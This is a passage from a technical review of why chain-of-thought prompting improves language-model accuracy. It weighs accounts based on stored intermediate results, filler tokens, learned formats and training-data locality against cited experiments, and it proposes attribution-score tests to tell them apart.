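For ordinary language models, the closest match to the five cups is a set of puzzles in which people swap objects. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that with five objects, written reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 16% to 58% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 19% to 84%. Guessing would give 20%. Gains this large fit the account, although 32 layers could handle a puzzle with only a handful of swaps.

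### Written numbers as program variables

If a model stores partial results in its reasoning text, removing the rest of that text should do little harm, and changing a result should change whatever the model calculates from it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested both predictions in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using a Qwen-2.5-1.5B model that they trained further on two tasks.

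One task was multiplying large numbers digit by digit. The other was finding the path with the largest total through a grid, moving only right or down. In a grid with 3 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row, the best totals at each cell are

$$\begin{matrix} 3 & 3 + 5 = 8 \\ 3 + 2 = 5 & \max(8, 5) + 4 = 12 \end{matrix}$$

The model wrote these totals one by one and then gave the last as its answer.

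The model almost always multiplied correctly when it wrote out steps, but without them it began to have difficulty at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. When Zhu and colleagues removed every word from the training examples and kept only numbers and symbols, performance stayed about the same or improved. They also replaced the digits of each stored number with a single special token whose vector encoded the whole number. Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication but fell by 9% on four-by-five grids. The stored values evidently mattered much more than the sentences around them.

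The researchers then changed a carried 2 to a 4 while the model was calculating 8493 × 7. The model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the altered carry should produce. Such changes succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid task. The most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. For example, when multiplying 7967 by the digit 1, it copied 7967 and ignored the altered carry.

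A stored result can matter even when altering it leaves the answer unchanged. In the small grid above, changing the 8 to a 1 should lower the answer from 12 to 9, because the path through the 5 is now better. Changing the 5 to a 1 should do nothing, since the 8 is still larger. The proper test, which Zhu and colleagues used, is whether the answer changes as the calculation requires.

They also found a limit on how much work the model could do between written results. When they merged neighbouring cells, so that the model had to perform up to three comparisons and additions for each stored value, it still managed numbers of one or two digits but got almost every larger number wrong. So the model needs both a place to store values and values close enough together that it can calculate each from the last.

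The main weakness of these experiments is that Zhu and colleagues trained the model on a fixed procedure in which each number follows from earlier ones, so training rewarded the model for relying on the written values. Ordinary models rely on written numbers less strictly than a program relies on its variables. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, rarely followed the mistakes that Jia and Mu inserted into its GSM8K reasoning, perhaps because it recalculated the right values in its later text.

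### Copying internal states into a direct answer

A model's reasoning text may not contain everything the model has worked out. Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another, can test what those states contribute. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 GSM8K questions, once with instructions to reason and once with instructions to give only the number. They took the vector at one token and one layer of the reasoning run, used it to replace the vector at the end of the number-only prompt, and let the model continue.

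For Llama, accuracy was 8.7% with direct answers and 84.6% with reasoning. The paper's headline figure, 99.5%, is the share of questions for which at least one copied state led to the right answer. These include nearly all of the questions that the reasoning run got wrong. With about 170 tokens of reasoning and roughly half of the 32 layers, a typical question allowed more than 2,500 attempts. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly work. Identifying the successful attempt also requires knowing the answer.

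The success rate of individual attempts is more informative. In Llama, it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer. As a control, the researchers took successful attempts on 100 questions and replaced the copied vectors with random ones of the same length, and 20.7% still succeeded. So the content of the copied states usually mattered, but some recoveries came from just disturbing the model. Because the control covers only attempts that had already worked, it is hard to say how much better the average copied state was than a random vector.

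What the model wrote after each copy helps explain the recoveries:

| Llama 3.1 8B's output after copying a state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

The copied state often led the model to write out reasoning despite the instruction not to. When the model answered directly, it did little better than the 8.7% it scored with the unaltered prompt, although the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from switching the model back to written reasoning, which let it calculate in the text as usual.

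The location of the useful states supports this interpretation. The states that worked best came from the first quarter of the reasoning, before most of the calculation had taken place. When the model had room to write, copying from the single best location in that quarter gave correct answers to up to 80% of the questions, close to the accuracy of ordinary reasoning. In Llama, copying states at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states at the results of calculations.

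That last comparison doesn't rule out stored results, because the experiment puts one state into a prompt that lacks the rest of the reasoning. The state at "13" in "16 − 3 = 13" may hold the 13 and still be useless without a plan for what to do next. States from later in the reasoning did best when the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, as one would expect if later states hold something closer to the answer. Even then, Mehrafarin and colleagues had to search at least 50 locations to recover the answers to a large share of the questions this way.

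### Rotating one state towards the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 85% by rotating one internal vector once, towards a direction chosen for each question. Written reasoning reached only 69%, so the extra computation of a long reasoning text may seem mostly unnecessary.

The construction of each direction weakens that conclusion. For every question, the model first wrote its reasoning. The researchers then tried copying the state at each reasoning token into the direct prompt, checked the resulting answer against the answer key, and divided the states into those that led to the correct answer and those that did not. With $c^+$ and $c^-$ as the averages of the two groups, the chosen direction was that of

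$$c^+ - 0.5\, c^-$$

So each direction used all the computation of a reasoning run, the computation of many patched runs, and the correct answer to the question.

On a yes-or-no question, this selection can supply the answer directly. If the correct answer is "yes", the successful states are those that make the model answer "yes", and their average will tend to do the same, even if the model could not interpret the question. Results for the unsuccessful states suggest that such information about the answer was present. When the researchers rotated the vector towards $c^-$, Llama's accuracy was 7% on true-or-false logic expressions and 8% on puzzles about who is lying. Random guessing would get about half of these right. Outputs with no readable answer counted as wrong, which could explain some of the shortfall.

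In one control, the researchers averaged the directions for all the questions in a task, which removes most of what is specific to one question. Accuracy with the averaged direction was 46%, the same as with the direct prompt. In a second control, they tried to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, and this did not improve accuracy either.

Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the arithmetic results, because a numerical answer has far more than two possible values. On GSM8K, Llama scored 86% with each question's own direction and wrote an average of 39 tokens, compared with 179 under chain-of-thought prompting. In one example it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71" before answering. The averaged direction also raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic, the only tasks where it added more than ten points. A direction shared by all questions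 can hardly contain the answer to each. The model may simply have started to write calculations again. If so, the experiment shows that the model can do arithmetic without most of the words in a reasoning text, but not that it can do so without writing intermediate results.

### Meaningless tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a model do more computation without writing anything relevant. Each dot gives the network another position to work at in each layer, so it can do more calculations in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the model has calculated, so they carry no results from the top layer back to the bottom, and the longest chain of dependent calculations remains $L$ layers. Under the theorems, a question followed by a polynomial number of dots is still a longer input to a network that answers at once, so filler can't make the five-cup problem solvable at every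 length if that problem is outside TC⁰.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) summarises early tests on commercial models in which replacing the reasoning with dots brought no benefit. Any gain those models got from chain-of-thought prompting therefore did not come from the extra tokens alone.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, so the failure was not a fixed limitation of the architecture. They learned to do so only when their training included suitable reasoning for the task, with steps the network can carry out in parallel. Mixing filler with reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier results did not reliably teach the skill. On longer versions of the problem, accuracy with filler stayed at its baseline. One model trained on a shorter version exceeded 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of the filler,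 so it probably made little use of the extra tokens.

More recent models benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* cites tests in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. In the paper's own experiments, the gain grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off and declined at very long lengths. Some of the benefit of reasoning in these models may therefore come from computation that doesn't depend on what the words say.

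The share of the chain-of-thought gain that filler tokens reproduce depends on how much ordinary reasoning improves accuracy on the same questions. If ordinary reasoning raised accuracy from 18% to 90%, for example, filler would reproduce 16 of the 72 points, or 22% of the gain. The remaining 78% would have to come from the content of the text, including the extra sequential steps that only informative tokens allow.

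Filler also complicates the idea of storage, because a model can keep partial results in its internal vectors at the dots. Zhu and colleagues suggest that filler helps this way. The answer could depend on results held at those positions, even though a reader would see only punctuation and changing the dots would not change any number stored in the text.

### What this predicts for attribution scores

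If a model stores partial results in its text, its answer should depend more on those results and less directly on the words of the question. In the example with 1,000 people, the model needs only the last written state to give the final answer, so the first person's action should affect that answer almost entirely through the states in between.

The lower scores on the question under chain-of-thought prompting fit this prediction, as does Pan and colleagues' finding that the reasoning text's share of the total attribution score rose as the text became longer. However, longer text could produce both findings without any storage. Scores on the stored results would be more specific evidence. "Tails," for example, should score much higher than nearby words that record nothing.

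A written result could get a high score even if the model didn't need to write it, because the model could work out the answer while reading the question, write it in the reasoning, and then copy it. To establish that the model needed to write the result, a researcher would also have to show that the model fails without the text and that altering the result alters the answer accordingly. Zhu and colleagues showed both, but only for a model trained on the procedure.

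Attribution scores for the question can't show whether chain-of-thought prompting improves answers by storing intermediate results or by making the model's use of the question steadier. Suppose two wordings of a coin question both lead the model to write "tails", and it then answers from that word. The question's direct influence on the answer will be close to zero for both wordings, so its scores will be small and will barely change. Wu and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a sign of stability, but here the scores are steady because the model stored the result.

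Relative spread is slightly more informative, because it would not change if storing intermediate results shrank all direct influence by the same factor. A fall in relative spread would therefore need another explanation, but it still wouldn't show that steadiness made the answers correct.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate the two accounts:

| Change | If steady direct influence produces the gain | If stored results produce the gain |
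|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with filler that keeps scores on the question small and steady | The gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
| Alter a stored result that the answer requires, and prevent the model from recalculating it | The answer mostly stays correct | The answer changes to match |
| Make the question's direct influence unsteady, but keep the stored results | Accuracy falls | Accuracy barely changes |

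The evidence on the first two favours stored results, at least for arithmetic, but it is incomplete because the filler studies did not report attribution scores. A defender of the stability account could also argue that steadier reading of the question helps the model write correct intermediate results. That version is compatible with storage, but scores that hold the reasoning text fixed and explain only the answer can't test it. To test it, researchers would have to measure the question's influence on each stored result as the model writes it, then disturb that influence and see whether the results are wrong more often.

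## Learned formats and patterns in the training data

Two other accounts attribute the improvement to text the model has seen, in the prompt or during training. The format account is that worked examples show the model what kind of text to write, which makes unhelpful continuations less likely. The locality account is that a model learns facts in small clusters, because most training documents cover only a few related topics, and that intermediate statements connect facts that rarely appear together.

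### How a format could raise accuracy

Suppose a model has two ways of responding to a maths problem. It is right 80% of the time when it calculates step by step, and 20% of the time when it makes a general remark and then guesses. If it calculates on only 30% of problems, its accuracy is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

If worked examples raise that share to 90%, accuracy rises to 0.74, although the model has become no better at calculating.

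The format account doesn't explain why calculating in steps works better than guessing. That requires another explanation, such as the storage of intermediate results, so both accounts can be true.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, replaced the reasoning in worked examples with reasoning that stayed on topic but made no sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer.

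They tested a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts. The Bamboogle scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Worked examples | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (standard prompting) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
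| Reasoning in a scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

The paper's summary reports that invalid examples achieve "over 80-90% of the performance" of valid ones. This is a share of the total score, not of the gain. On GSM8K, the share of the gain is

$$\frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} \approx 0.73$$

and on Bamboogle it is about 0.76. Wu and colleagues misreport the result as 80–90% of the performance increase, and they describe the incorrect steps as the model's own output.

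The incorrect steps were in the prompt's examples, but when the model's final answer was correct, its own reasoning was almost always valid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can reason badly and still benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Inserting mistakes into a model's own reasoning does sometimes change its answer.

Valid examples also had a clear advantage. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, only one of the two prompts led to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 62 where the invalid examples succeeded, but the valid ones succeeded on the other 134, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

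The off-topic examples lowered accuracy the most. The researchers read 20 of the resulting GSM8K outputs and found that 15 were also off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. This supports the format account, because the model copied a feature of the examples and its accuracy fell.

### Changing symbols, patterns and text

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided worked examples into symbols (such as numbers and dates), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text, then changed one component at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible.

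| Worked examples | GSM8K | Sports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, unchanged | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 |
| No patterns | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 |
| Patterns only | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 |
| Text in an unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the examples in a chain-of-thought prompt mainly show the model what to put in its output, not how to solve the task. On GSM8K, replacing every number in the examples with a Greek letter didn't make much difference, and neither did using false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7.

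Their broader claims fit some tasks better than others. They call symbols mostly immaterial, but replacing symbols with placeholders removed more than half of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on date questions. GSM8K examples without equations kept about two thirds of the gain, although they call patterns necessary.

The sports task is the clearest exception. When the examples linked players to the wrong sports, the false content did affect the answers, and accuracy fell to 46%, well below standard prompting and slightly below guessing. Perhaps a model has seen so much correct arithmetic that a few false equations can't displace it, while its knowledge of who plays which sport is easier to disturb. Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since none of their changes had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which had already trained on written reasoning for both kinds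 of task.

### Worked examples in newer models

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples no longer improve the mathematical reasoning of strong open models such as Qwen2.5. Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the answer in a marked box. On GSM8K, the prompt without examples scored highest when the scoring program took the answer from the box. Examples had appeared to help when the program instead took the last number in each response as the answer.

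Worked examples can appear to help partly because they make answers easier for a program to find. This doesn't undermine the 2022 comparisons, because standard prompting also included examples that showed how to present an answer.

After the correction, examples still clearly helped older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5, replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. So the format account may be right about 2022 models but irrelevant to newer ones, which write out steps without needing an example.

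### Template adherence

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether following a template correlates with answering correctly. Their template has quantities from the question, an operation, a result and a closing statement, as in "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5." They gave five models GSM8K questions with worked examples written either for GSM8K or for other tasks, and counted how often the responses matched the template. The count correlated with accuracy in all five models, with coefficients from 0.75 to 0.92, and was statistically significant in four.

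Yang and colleagues attribute the non-significant correlation of 0.75 to the model's small size. But in a standard two-sided test, a correlation that strong is non-significant only with seven or fewer data points, so they seem to have computed each correlation from very few prompts.

The correlation could also arise if the template had no effect. A model that writes out an operation and its result has done part of the calculation, so the storage account predicts the same correlation. And because a program extracted the answers, a response without the closing statement could count as wrong even if it contained the right number. Researchers could test the template's effect by having a model write the same calculations in a different form and checking whether accuracy falls.

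Models also assigned higher probability to their next token under chain-of-thought prompting, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the template narrows the options. However, a model that has just written "3 + 2 = 5" will assign higher probability to 5 whether or not it is following a template.

The researchers then counted active neurons, the units inside each layer whose output is above zero. In the last third of the layers, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the count on tasks with open-ended answers, such as GSM8K, and increased it on tasks with fixed options, such as coin flips. They suggest that reasoning narrows a wide search in open-ended tasks and leads the model to evaluate every option in fixed-option tasks.

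These counts are averages over everything the model wrote. Standard prompting produces little more than "The answer is 5", whereas chain-of-thought prompting produces several sentences, so the difference could come from the extra words. Comparing only the answer token would be fairer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings suggest mechanisms but don't establish causes.

### Three variables and a missing link

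*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposed the locality account. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of Paris. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets a model use both facts.

The same idea works with probabilities. Let $A$ be heavy rain, $B$ a flooded road and $C$ a late bus, and suppose that rain delays the bus only by flooding the road. The training texts mention rain with floods and floods with late buses, but never rain with late buses. Then

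$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If rain floods the road 90% of the time, and the bus is late 80% of the time when the road is flooded and 20% when it isn't, the probability of a late bus after rain is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The theorem is about a chain of variables and an idealised model trained only on neighbouring pairs. Training also pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess, here 0.5. The model's estimates for pairs it has seen lie between the truth and 0.5. It has no data on rain and late buses together, so its direct estimate for that pair is exactly 0.5.

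Suppose each learned estimate is 80% truth and 20% uniform guess. The model then puts the probability of a flood after rain at 0.82, and that of a late bus at 0.74 with a flood and 0.26 without. Going through the flood gives

$$0.82 \times 0.74 + 0.18 \times 0.26 \approx 0.65$$

This is wrong by 0.09, while the direct estimate is wrong by 0.24. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables always has the lower bias in this setting. (If the true probability happened to equal the uniform guess, both routes would be right.)

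### The experiment with artificial data

Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea on networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on lists of values such as "X42=1". Each list covered only variables close together in the network, and certain pairs of related variables never appeared in the same list. The models then had to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair from the value of the other, either immediately or after writing values for other variables.

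The estimates were significantly more accurate when the model wrote out intermediate values, and letting it choose the variables worked about as well as supplying the ideal ones. Writing out values for irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit did not come just from writing more text.

Two changes to the training data removed the benefit of intermediate values. When each list contained nearly all the variables, intermediate values made no substantial difference. When the lists grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model did not learn reliable relationships that it could combine. Direct estimates were already almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together during local training.

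The experimental setup favours the account in some ways. The researchers selected pairs of strongly related variables, because otherwise a model could do well by ignoring the observed variable. They also averaged each estimate over ten written texts, and the error was high with only a few. They say their findings apply mainly to prompting without worked examples.

### Locality in language models

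*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar test in a real language model. After further training on invented facts in separate documents, Llama 3 8B completely failed to combine two facts without written reasoning. It sometimes succeeded when both facts had been in the same training document or were together in the prompt. The model had the same number of layers in every case, so a shortage of computation can't explain the difference between separate and shared documents.

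*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) later argued instead that the failure occurs because further training stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step needs it as an entity to look up. Facts stored in the latter form combined more often than the model's existing knowledge did. If this explanation is right, the form in which the model learned the facts matters more than their separation.

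*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that the later layers often don't use the linking fact even when the model has retrieved it. Writing "Paris" would solve this problem by feeding the word into the first layer. That benefit comes from sequential computation and could occur even if France and the climate of Paris often appeared together in training.

The locality account can explain the large gains on maths only if it covers procedures as well as facts. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition. The model can solve 7 × 26, which was never in its training data, using steps that were: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

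### Long reasoning learned by reinforcement

Neither account easily applies to models that learn to write long reasoning through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. These models need no worked examples. Even if training has made the format a habit, a defender of the format account would still have to explain why that format earned more reward.

Showing a model the format of long reasoning is not enough to reproduce its benefits. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models worked examples taken from the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. These examples generally worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat a prompt without examples, and the models did not reflect on their own work. Training on such texts might be more effective. Yang and colleagues cite work by Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) in which models still succeeded without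 the usual keywords as long as the reasoning kept its structure.

Worked examples can also mislead reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was asked to find numbers divisible by 22 using the digits 1 to 8. A worked example had split the same digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model copied this step. The paper treats the copying as an error, but if the number uses each digit once, it is divisible by 11 only when the digits in odd and even positions both add up to 18. This case therefore shows copying more clearly than harm. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found that worked examples sometimes help reasoning models by reducing excessive second-guessing.

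The locality account also doesn't easily explain why a model second-guesses itself. It describes reasoning as a chain of variables from the observation to the target, with no return to correct an earlier step. In the experiment with artificial data, the length of the text had little relation to accuracy. Reinforcement learning could also weaken the conditions the account depends on, because training a model on its own long texts puts previously separate facts side by side.

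### What each account predicts for attribution scores

| Text being scored | Format account | Locality account |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Strong influence on the structure of the reasoning, and little change when their numbers change | No special role |
| Question | Strong influence on the numbers and names in the reasoning | Strong influence on the first linking statement, and little direct influence on the answer |
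| Reasoning text | Words that mark the structure influence what comes next | The linking fact has a strong influence on the answer |

Wu and colleagues' main results cover only the relevant words of the question, and their scores explain the answer token. The format account, however, is mostly about how the worked examples influence the reasoning.

In the closest check on worked examples, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the symbols with placeholders and found nearly identical attention patterns in PaLM, as the format account predicts. But similar attention weights can carry different information. Yang and colleagues found that words for actions and sequence in the reasoning tended to match the worked examples, while numbers in arithmetic tasks more often matched the question. This also fits the format account, but shared words don't prove that the examples influenced the reasoning, since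 the model might have written a word like "then" without them.

Worked examples usually share a format, so leave-one-out scores could miss its influence unless researchers remove the examples as a group.

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) computed gradient scores for the reasoning text on MMLU-Pro exam questions. The high-scoring stretches averaged 2.22 tokens. Whether that is unusually short depends on the share $f$ of tokens that count as high-scoring. If those tokens were chosen at random, the average stretch in a long text would be about $1/(1-f)$ tokens, or 1.25 for a fifth of the tokens and 2 for half.

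They also shuffled finished reasoning texts before the model answered. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9% without reasoning, 84.2% with the intact text, 83.5% with the sentences shuffled and 69.6% with all the words shuffled. Scrambling the worked examples did far more harm in the 2022 experiments, perhaps because a model needs the right order to write good reasoning but can still use finished reasoning that is out of order.

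Wang and Wei conclude that short groups of words provide much of the benefit. This is locality within the reasoning text, whereas the account that Prystawski and colleagues proposed concerns facts that occur together in the training data, so Wang and Wei's scores don't test it.

No study appears to have run that test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on pairs of facts that appear in the same documents and a second copy on the same facts in separate documents, then have both write the linking fact before answering. If the locality account is right, the second copy's answer should depend more on the written link. The question should have more direct influence on the first copy's answer, and removing the link should do less harm there.
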